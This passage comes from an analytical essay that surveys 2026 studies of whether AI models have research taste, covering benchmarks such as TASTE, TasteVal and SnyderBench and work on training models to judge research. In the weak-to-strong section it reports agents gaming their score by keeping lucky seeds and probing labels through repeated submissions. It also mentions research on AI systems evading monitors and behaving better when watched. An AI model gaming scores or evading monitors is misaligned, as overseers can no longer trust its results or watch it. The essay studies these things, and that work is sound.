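Some of the shortfall comes from the way the comparison was set up, because a 2026 paper had at least 1,135 other human papers to match but usually only 300 proposals from a given model and set-up. When Zhong and colleagues let two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the match rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level. People also had newer literature, an advantage that is harder to remove. Researchers writing in June 2026 could read what had appeared in March, while the agents' literature stopped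 in December. Some of the agreement among human papers must therefore come from researchers reacting to the same new model or method, which requires no special foresight.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community works on but rarely turn them into the approaches it pursues. If so, strategic taste would be the easier half for models. Their data only partly support this conclusion. The next table shows, for each part of the idea, the share of 2026 papers on automated research that matched at least one other paper or AI proposal, averaged over the four set-ups they tried.

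| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

Matches on approach are rare for humans and models alike, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Relative to the human papers, DeepSeek's model did badly on all four parts, and worst on the research plan. Llama 4 Scout came closer to the human level on approaches than on problems, contrary to the general conclusion.

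Most of the evidence that models find the right directions also comes from agents that were given a topic, so it doesn't show much strategic taste. DeepSeek's agents covered nearly all of the human tasks when each had an assigned topic and could read the other agents' proposals. Without an assigned topic, they missed about half. Their proposals used 36 task labels, compared with 200 in the human papers, and nearly half of all their labels were for two tasks, testing AI agents and verifying scientific claims.

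### Is it bad taste to leave the crowd?

Matching what people publish is different from having good taste, since a researcher who founded a new field in 2026 might match nobody until 2028. Zhong and colleagues accept this and say their score measures agreement with the community's choices, which doesn't by itself show whether a proposal is good. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models they tested, matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

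Those reviewers' ratings are better evidence of whether the unusual proposals were good. Eleven people with reviewing experience rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was small for presentation and largest for expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, and those that did match one scored 54. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

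This is some evidence, but the comparison favors the papers. Researchers had already done the work in the papers and chosen to publish it, while the proposals included ideas that a human researcher would have dropped after a week. Reviewers also read the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. The reviewers correctly identified 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, so the review was not very blind. The comparison between matched and unmatched proposals avoids most of these problems, since AI wrote both. Their overall ratings were almost the same, at 39 and 38. Moving away from popular ideas seems to have made the proposals somewhat less plausible but very little worse otherwise, as far as anyone can tell before trying them.

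A more worrying possibility is that models all depart from common research choices in the same way. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 23 to 39 percent of the AI ideas and 5 percent of the human ones. The human ideas more often involved explaining or measuring something.

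The task probably encouraged this. Asking for a gap across a handful of papers invites an answer that connects them, whereas the human authors may have started from a failed experiment or an odd result. Still, every model showed the pattern. Looking at ideas one at a time also doesn't reveal it. An AI annotator judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas described the obstacle they addressed about as precisely as the human ideas did. A laboratory that judged proposals individually might approve a hundred good ones before noticing that they were all of the same kind.

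### Citations and an admired scholar

Another standard is how much attention research gets. *TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a stand-in for strategic taste. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 and kept 38 that proposed new ways to train language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It tracked each paper's citations for 15 months. A language model then read short descriptions of two papers at a time, without results, and recommended one. *TastyBench* computed a ranking from all these choices and compared it with the ranking by citations.

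Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally bad at telling which papers had gathered citations faster. Asking this directly or asking which project to pursue made no difference, and longer summaries didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking by citations. The paper treats this correlation as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, and the models fell short of it without such hints about the results.

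Citations are a doubtful measure of taste, as the authors admit. A paper from a famous laboratory with plenty of chips may be cited often even if its idea was poor. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would have avoided ideas that failed. Nobody has given the test to people, who might do no better. The poor results mean fairly little because the test used only 38 papers from one narrow area of one field, and the models were from 2025.

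In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) instead compared AI proposals with a human researcher's work. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's doctoral advisor, as examples of good taste. The graders were AI models and doctoral students who didn't know Snyder's work well. Each comparison paired an AI proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, and the graders didn't know which was which. They judged which study would answer its own question more convincingly, and which would teach more about an important question if nobody knew the answers yet.

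This test, SnyderBench, is unusually helpful here because it scores each proposal's question and design separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Nearly all the new models from January 2026 onward won more often than they lost, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing separates otherwise similar cases.

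Their questions did not improve in the same way. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 scored 93 percent on design, but no OpenAI model reached 50 percent on questions. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder. With 19 models in the test, one such result could be luck, especially since Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, didn't repeat it.

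The models faced a hard standard, because Snyder's entries were highly cited papers from a long career, while each model had 15 attempts and all the usable ones counted. A more basic problem is that Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be a meaningful target, or that people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation works only if the graders could tell which proposals came from AI, which is possible given how often the IdeaTaste reviewers could.

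### How far strategic taste lags

Disagreement among graders can make a model's scores on two skills differ even when the model is equally good at both. Suppose graders recognize the better design in 90 percent of comparisons and the better question in only 20 percent, and guess in the rest. A model that was always better than Snyder at both would win 95 percent of the comparisons on design and 60 percent on questions. Most of the gap between Astra 6.2's two scores could therefore come from the graders.

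Guessing alone can't bring a score below 50 percent, though. If most models really are below that, at least some graders must have consistently preferred Snyder's questions. The same noise would also make the models look closer to Snyder than they are, since in this example a model whose questions were always worse would still win 40 percent of the time. Better grading is possible in some fields. In Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), *TASTE*, experienced AI safety researchers who had discussed their disagreements agreed on which proposal was better about 77 percent of the time, while the best model agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

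Strategic taste probably lags behind experimental taste in the newest models. The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested had a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the experts, while rTaste did not clearly show that models' rankings were better than the order in which they had written the items down. SnyderBench supports the same conclusion within a single set of proposals. The remaining studies are weaker evidence than their main results make them seem, because they used cheaper or older models. Experimental taste improved fastest after December 2025, so a test of experimental taste on earlier models would also have missed most of that improvement.

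Another part of the gap may come from differences in feedback rather than strategy. In TasteVal a model learns the result of each experiment before it designs the next, but in all the tests of ideas it must choose before seeing any results. Perhaps models are good at learning from feedback and mediocre at judging without it, whether choosing an experiment or a whole direction. Real laboratories do get feedback on their directions, only more slowly. A model that could try five directions with little compute and drop four might do well without much foresight. The trials would still use some experiment compute, so this approach would help least at a company already short of chips.

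None of these tests measures how much compute a better choice of problem would save, so forecasters can't put a rate for strategic taste into their models as they did with the TasteVal result. Kanke proposes a study that comes closer, in which an agent and human researchers would get the same fixed research budget. The agent would divide its budget among its own ideas and could change the division after the first results. If it found as many good results as the humans for half the money, its multiplier for choosing what to work on would be 2.

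## Tests of judgment about AI safety research

If AI models judge safety research less well than capabilities research, automating research would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Such a gap would also be evidence against judgment being one general skill. The most direct evidence comes from TASTE, in which Baig and colleagues compared models' choices between AI safety proposals with those of experienced researchers. Most models did little better than chance. But AI agents have done very well on safety problems with a clear score, so their performance may depend less on the topic than on whether anyone can check the work.

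### How TASTE compares models with researchers

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the safety group Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, such as why defenses that do well in tests fail against new attacks. The team dropped the weaker questions and added some of its own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection narrowed these to three per question, or 135 in all. One of them was to test whether an AI system evades its monitors more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

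Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored the proposals for each question and rated their confidence. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of someone in the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68 percent. Averaging the two partners' first scores did not produce a similar gain, so the discussions seem to have contributed to the higher agreement.

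To get clear cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. A single researcher supplied the preferred answer for about 40 percent of the pairs.

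The human figure of 77 percent is an indirect estimate. Often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took an outside researcher's score for each one and checked which was higher. Other ways of applying the ten-appearance limit would have given between 70 and 82 percent. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

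### Results close to guessing

Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the researchers' favorite in 60 percent of pairs, and the other 18 models scored between 41 and 59 percent. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because many pairs share a proposal.

Even Fable 5's lead could be luck. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average, and the scores would have been about as spread out as the real ones. Fable 5 does show some sign of skill, since it improved from 48 to 60 percent as it put more effort into reasoning and gained about as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

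Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The researchers' own agreement on those pairs was 76 percent, so Fable 5 may be nearly as good as they are at judging them. It scored only 31 percent on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Everyone was instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did. Five leading models based 42 percent of their explanations for same-question pairs mainly on this, compared with 5 percent for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised those models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, but it lowered Fable 5's score on different-question pairs from 69 to 61 percent.

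Models also weighed the proposals differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues had the same five models compare the novelty of the two proposals in each pair, and the models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But novelty had little to do with which proposals the models preferred. They mostly favored the ones they considered important, and their views on importance poorly predicted the researchers' preferences. A model may therefore recognize a quality that experts value but give it almost no weight, which is probably easier to correct than a failure to recognize it.

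### What agreement with experts shows

A model that reliably matched experienced researchers could usefully take over some of their reviewing, even if nobody knew how often the researchers were right. But agreement with researchers doesn't show that the research they prefer would make AI safer. The study did not carry out the proposals, and in Si and colleagues' experiment early ratings only weakly predicted how ideas turned out. A model with better judgment than these ten researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

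How Baig and colleagues selected the proposals may make models look like worse judges than they are. Early on, an Opus 4.6 grader kept the best of every four proposals, which probably removed many of the flaws that models can spot. The remaining differences are more likely to be ones that models miss. In ordinary use, a model might be quite good at rejecting the worst proposals in a large set.

### Safety problems with a clear score

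People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), studied a small version of this problem in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. The aim is to train the strong model on those labels so that it does as well as it would have with correct ones. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

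(student trained by the method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent, that of a student trained on correct labels is 80 percent, and that of a student trained by the new method is 75 percent, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the first two, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the two people only tuned existing ones. The result is good evidence that agents can make progress on this problem, but it doesn't show that the agents' judgment was better than a person's.

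The agents could try many ideas that failed, because each training run took less than two hours and gave a clear score they could compare with earlier ones. In preliminary trials, the agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues gave them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and committing to them wasted computing time. The agents did best when each started from a different broad direction and found its own ideas from there. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether a problem like this needs taste or only diversity.

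Agents can also exploit a score. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents could also find the correct label by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. They could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another top method brought no clear improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

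A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten known failings of AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear and revealing private information. Agents running Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduced each failing on several public tests without much harm to the model's general abilities. The top method for each failing also helped on a test the agents had never seen. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65 percent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

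For seven of the failings, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. However, the safety researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The human results show how hard it is to judge safety ideas in advance. For three of the seven failings, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, though a method had to improve every test to score above zero. The ideas weren't much help as starting points either, since thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

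### Arguments without a checkable answer

Much safety research depends on arguments that no available experiment can settle, such as arguments about whether a plan for controlling future AI systems overlooks something important. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of this kind of reasoning into one score.

The largest test, with 60 percent of the weight, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as AI risk, philosophy and decision theory. Models rate the arguments, and Epoch AI describes the score as 100 times the correlation between the models' ratings and the experts'. People can often agree on whether an objection is good without agreeing on who is right, and the test relies on this.

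One example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection almost no credit, because the first premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4, however, rated the objection's strength at 0.9 out of 1.

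The other two tests count for 20 percent each. One measures whether a model's opinions are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't consider two events together more likely than one of them alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behavior or the model has to deal with copies of itself.

Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100, plus or minus 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91, because experts disagree somewhat about the arguments. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and they loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on the rated arguments in about a year. Fable 5 got 98 percent of the decision questions right, but those do have correct answers, and Epoch AI notes that guessing would score 40 percent.

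One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so the test partly measures agreement with one person. A model might also score fairly well by inferring from style who probably wrote an argument. In the earlier version of the dataset, arguments written by AI were weak more often than others, while long ones by the researchers were almost always strong.

### Safety judgment and capabilities judgment

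Three Anthropic models took both TASTE and TasteVal. On TasteVal, the newer Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time. In the standard version of TASTE, the model predicts a particular researcher's verdict. Baig and colleagues also tried a version in which the model gives its own opinion.

| | TasteVal compute multiplier | TASTE, predicting a researcher | TASTE, own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
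| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% | 62% |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 77% | 77% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose about elevenfold, while the standard TASTE score stayed near 50 percent. Scores on the own-opinion version rose steadily. That improvement could be real, since predicting one person's taste is a different skill from having good taste. But Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from 2025, also scored 62 percent on that version, so the rise may be mostly noise. Opus 5 scored well below the researchers on TASTE and slightly above the experts on TasteVal.

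AI has had mixed results in both capabilities research and safety research. TasteVal's task of making models resist hostile prompts is safety work, and the agents in the weak-to-strong study did well on another safety problem. Models have also done poorly at choosing between capabilities ideas before seeing any results, as in Kanke's study.

How hard the work is to check explains these results better than its topic does. Agents running Opus 4.6 recovered nearly the whole gap in the weak-to-strong problem, yet the same model scored 45 percent on TASTE. Opus 5 also seemed to do worse on TasteVal when it couldn't see a score.

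Safety research may contain more work that is hard to check than capabilities research does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train an AI to satisfy human reviewers, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them could create false confidence. A bad capabilities idea usually becomes obvious when the new model performs poorly, but a bad safety argument could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is in use. These are arguments, not measurements, and the steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that models can improve at hard-to-check work too.

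Disagreement among experts explains much less. If every researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability *q*, two researchers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 77 percent when *q* is about 0.87. If the answers in TASTE are that reliable, a model that matches them 60 percent of the time picks the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. Correcting for noise therefore adds four points to Fable 5's score and ten to the researchers', which widens the gap. The results on undisputed pairs, where most of the outside comparisons supported the preferred answer, are consistent with this. Fable 5 scored only 64 percent on those pairs, and Kimi K3, the second-best model, scored 57 percent.

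The calculation assumes that a better proposal exists and that researchers agree only because they see it. They might instead agree because they share the tastes of the small community that trained them. In the recorded discussions, 23 percent of disagreements were about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21 percent were about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments could settle the factual disagreements, but disagreements about how to weigh these criteria may have no right answer for a model to learn.

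The design of the tests probably explains another large part of the gap. TASTE, unlike TasteVal, gives models no results to learn from. The newest model in TASTE is Opus 5, released in July 2026, so TASTE's results leave out some of the models that did best on TasteVal. But the gap might be larger if the human standards were equally demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best of a few specialists, while TASTE's figure reflects typical researchers, who sometimes judged work outside their own area.

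### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison of models' judgment in safety and capabilities research would change only the topic. The same models, at the same reasoning effort, would choose the better proposal from pairs in each field, with all proposals of similar length and from the same source. The expert judges in the two fields would have similar experience and would discuss and filter their preferences in the same way. Researchers would need about 350 independent pairs in each field to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 60 percent from one of 70 percent, far more than TASTE's 92 overlapping pairs. They would also have to correct for any difference between the fields in how often the experts agreed.

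Models and experts could design experiments in both fields, with and without a visible score, to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of how hard the results are to check. If the models fell further behind the experts on safety whether or not the score was visible, something about the topic itself would be the problem. If hiding the score hurt the models equally in both fields, safety research would be at a disadvantage only because more of it lacks a score.

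Researchers could also randomly select proposals from each field and carry them out to see whether the experts had preferred the more successful ones. This would be harder for safety, because someone would have to decide what counts as success. Chen and colleagues could measure progress on deception because public tests for it already existed, but nobody has a test for a failing that has not yet appeared in any model.

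## Training research taste and its transfer between fields

Training an AI system to judge safety research better would speed up capabilities research only to the extent that the same judgment works in both fields. Several groups have trained models to judge research, and two of them tested their models outside the field they were trained on. What those tests show depends on what research taste consists of, and there are two main views on this.

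### Taste as accumulated experience

On the first view, taste is a feel for which experiments are likely to be informative. Researchers get it from experiments they ran or watched, and to a lesser extent from textbooks and talking to experts. Like a factory's stock of machines, it grows with investment and wears out. It wears out because researchers forget things and their field adopts methods that their old rules of thumb don't fit.

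Suppose a laboratory's experiments add 100 units of taste a year, and half of the existing stock goes out of date each year. The stock settles at 200 units, where gains and losses are equal. If the laboratory learned twice as much from each experiment, the stock would settle at 400. Running twice as many experiments would add the same amount of taste each year, but the stock would settle below 400 because faster research also makes old experience go out of date sooner.

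More thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, but each extra hour adds less until new results come in. Reading every textbook would give an AI a large one-time boost. AI systems also have a big advantage in that thousands of copies could pool what they learn from far more experiments than any person sees in a career.

This view predicts that research taste transfers partially between fields. Some habits, such as looking for tests that could prove an idea wrong, are useful everywhere, but a chemist who moves into biology has to learn which results are surprising there. As an invented example, if a safety experiment improves a researcher's taste in capabilities research 40 percent as much as a capabilities experiment does, 300 safety experiments improve it as much as 120 capabilities experiments. The real percentage is an open question.

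### Taste as a by-product of general ability

On the opposing view, taste mostly comes with general ability. A model that knows more and reasons better will choose better experiments in every field, whether or not anyone trains it to.

General language models appear to have some useful research judgment without special training. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), such models chose which of an AI agent's proposed solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing. About 40 percent of the larger gain therefore depended on the pilots. With either version, the agent needed only about 15 hours to match what it achieved alone in 24.

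Models that haven't been trained in research taste also have their own preferences about where research should go next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next directions for machine learning projects. One direction in each pair came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction on 45 to 68 percent of pairs. On 15 to 36 percent, they chose the alternative regardless of which option came first, and most of these choices stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models also often agreed with one another, and at least four rejected the authors' direction on 24 of the pairs.

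A rule that picked whichever direction was worded more like the rest of the paper would have matched the authors 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the models, so disagreeing with the authors isn't necessarily bad taste. Trehan and Chopra didn't train any models and studied only machine learning, so their results show that models have default preferences but not how far those preferences extend.

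If taste comes only from general ability, training a model narrowly on safety judgment would do little to improve that judgment and would cause little spillover. Companies would get better safety judgment mainly by building more capable models, so the spillover problem would be as bad as it could be.

### Training models to pick the better idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the first of the training studies, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, along with the results for each. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had worked better, and let it search older papers before answering. On 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea, it was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent before training.

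On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five human experts was right 49 percent of the time, and the trained system was right 64 percent of the time. The system also got 64 percent on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, but 21 correct answers out of 33 are too few to rule out guessing.

The older GPT-3.5 learned much less from the same data, improving from 45 to 54 percent. This fits the view that taste depends on general ability. But GPT-3.5's knowledge ended in 2021, so it may have learned less because its experience was out of date, which would fit the first view.

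Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for language processing, and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about nine-tenths of them. It then picked the better idea in 77.1 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which did not have this training. The test pairs were fairly similar to the training pairs, since both came from the same leaderboards and years.

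Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, including speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The trained model fell to 45.7 percent and lost its lead over GPT-5, which fell to 46.0 percent. GPT-5's 15-point drop suggests that the new pairs were harder in general, partly because they included ideas with nearly equal scores. The trained model dropped by 31 points, so roughly half of its fall probably comes from poor transfer.

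These studies show the model each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count an answer only if it is right both times, so a score of 46 percent is better than it looks. A model that guesses afresh each time scores 25 percent, but one that picks at random and keeps the same choice after the swap scores 50 percent. Training can therefore raise a score a lot just by teaching a model to ignore the order. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored at most 13 percent on the new fields, which suggests that it often chose by position.

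The best trained version scored 49.1 percent in the new fields. On the original test, the trained models answered more than 85 percent of pairs consistently. If they were equally consistent in the new fields, the best version was right on at most 58 percent of the pairs it answered consistently, only slightly better than chance. If it was less consistent there, its judgment of the ideas was better than this figure suggests.

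Transfer to neighboring fields went better. On the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, which include computer vision and robotics as well as language processing, the best version scored 67.5 percent, down from 71.4 percent on its home test. Mule and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train this version to reason before answering. The version trained only to name the winner scored higher on the home test but lower on both outside tests, perhaps because it had learned more facts about particular leaderboards. The written reasoning may not explain the difference, since it had shrunk to superficial remarks, such as noting that one idea was more recent.

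### Training on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of the larger of two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. This was slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not trained on this task and scored 81.6 percent.

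They then trained separate versions on computer science papers alone. Physics is a good test of how well these versions transfer, because it supplied 83 percent of the pairs in the full training set. The table shows accuracy on physics papers. The last column is the improvement from training on computer science alone divided by the improvement from training on all fields.

| Model | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | Share of improvement |
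|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% | 39% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.8% | 66.5% | 73.2% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 98% |

About two-fifths of the improvement carried over from computer science to physics for the two Qwen3 models, and nearly all of it did for the two larger Qwen2.5 models, where training on half a million physics pairs added almost nothing. More may have carried over for the Qwen2.5 models because they had more to gain from learning to ignore the order of the papers, which helps equally in any field. The computer science versions had only about a tenth as much training data, so the shares that carried over might have been higher with equal amounts.

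Transfer to biology was weaker. After training on all the fields, the two Qwen3 models improved by 3 and 6 points on biology papers from another website, compared with 19 and 13 points on the main test. The biology test had 160 pairs, so improvements that small could be luck.

It's also unclear how much of this is research taste. Broad topics and widely useful tools attract citations in every field, and a model could learn that without learning what makes an experiment informative. Tong and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher or covered similar topics. The models also improved at predicting which conference papers reviewers had scored higher, but reviewers and citing authors may be influenced by the same research fashions.

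The results count against the view that taste is only a by-product of general ability. The two Qwen3 models got much better at this kind of judgment, while their scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and science changed by at most 1.5 points. Taste also showed little sign of going out of date within a year. The larger model judged 83.4 percent of pairs from January to July 2025 correctly and 81.4 percent of those from the last four months, though its training papers ended in 2024. The kinds of papers people cite may change more slowly than the training methods that work.

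Tong and colleagues also used a judge trained on citations to grade another model's research ideas during that model's training. Nobody carried out the resulting ideas, but three AI models preferred them to those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. The figure was 73 percent when an untrained judge did the grading, so training the judge on citations accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

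### Borrowing results from other experiments

Predicting citations is very different from choosing experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer task, predicting how much proposed changes would help, which is similar to TasteVal's prediction test. The researchers put records of 2,653 AI experiments, which had used about 172,000 GPU hours, in Claude Opus 5's prompt instead of training a model on them.

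Wang and colleagues scored how well the predicted ranking of changes matched the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. Records from the same set-up raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from four other set-ups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

A fairer comparison used searches for improvements to one small language model. In each search, Opus 5 chose 24 experiments, starting with 244 records from the same set-up, 244 from other set-ups, or none. Compared with having no records, the best improvement it found was 15.8 percent larger with records from the same set-up and 11.6 percent larger with records from other set-ups. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over, although this is an average of only five searches. The set-ups were also similar, since all of them trained small language models from scratch.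 Safety research on detecting deception differs from research on training methods much more than these set-ups differ from each other.

In one comparison, experience made more difference than general ability. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models on a single set-up, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.64 versus 0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest effort raised its score to 0.89.

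General ability still mattered for using the records. A simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments did worse with records from other set-ups than Opus 5 did with none. In one case, the statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, would improve the model, because most similar changes had helped in other set-ups. But this set-up already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by almost exactly as much as Opus 5 had predicted without records.

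The practical benefit of borrowed records was small in absolute terms. When Opus 5 picked three experiments out of sixteen, the records cut how much it lost on average by missing the best one by about half, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. That improvement is smaller than the variation between identical runs, whose scores typically differed by 0.003 to 0.006.

### Habits and facts

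Findings about whether a particular method helps, as in the Muon case, can mislead researchers when the set-up changes. Habits such as using controls, measuring noise and choosing tests that separate two explanations should transfer much better, because the reasons for them are the same everywhere.

Only some research taste transfers between fields. A researcher has to check that a result isn't due to chance when testing either a deception monitor or a filter for training text. But knowing that models behave better when they detect a monitor helps little in choosing a filter.

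The training studies provide little evidence about experimental habits, because their models learned only which idea had won or which paper had more citations, and that feedback doesn't reward using a good control. The results mostly concern the transfer of facts and rough cues to success, so they could greatly understate how well training in good experimental habits would transfer.

Such training could help, since Fable 5.1 was worse than TasteVal's experts at ruling out luck. Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's experiments follow up improvements that were only luck, and a model could prevent this by using 5 percent of the laboratory's GPU time for repeated runs. The laboratory would save 15 percent of its GPU time and get the same useful work done about 1.18 times as fast. The gain would be the same whether the model had learned to check results this way from safety experiments or capabilities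 experiments.

### When safety training would spill over

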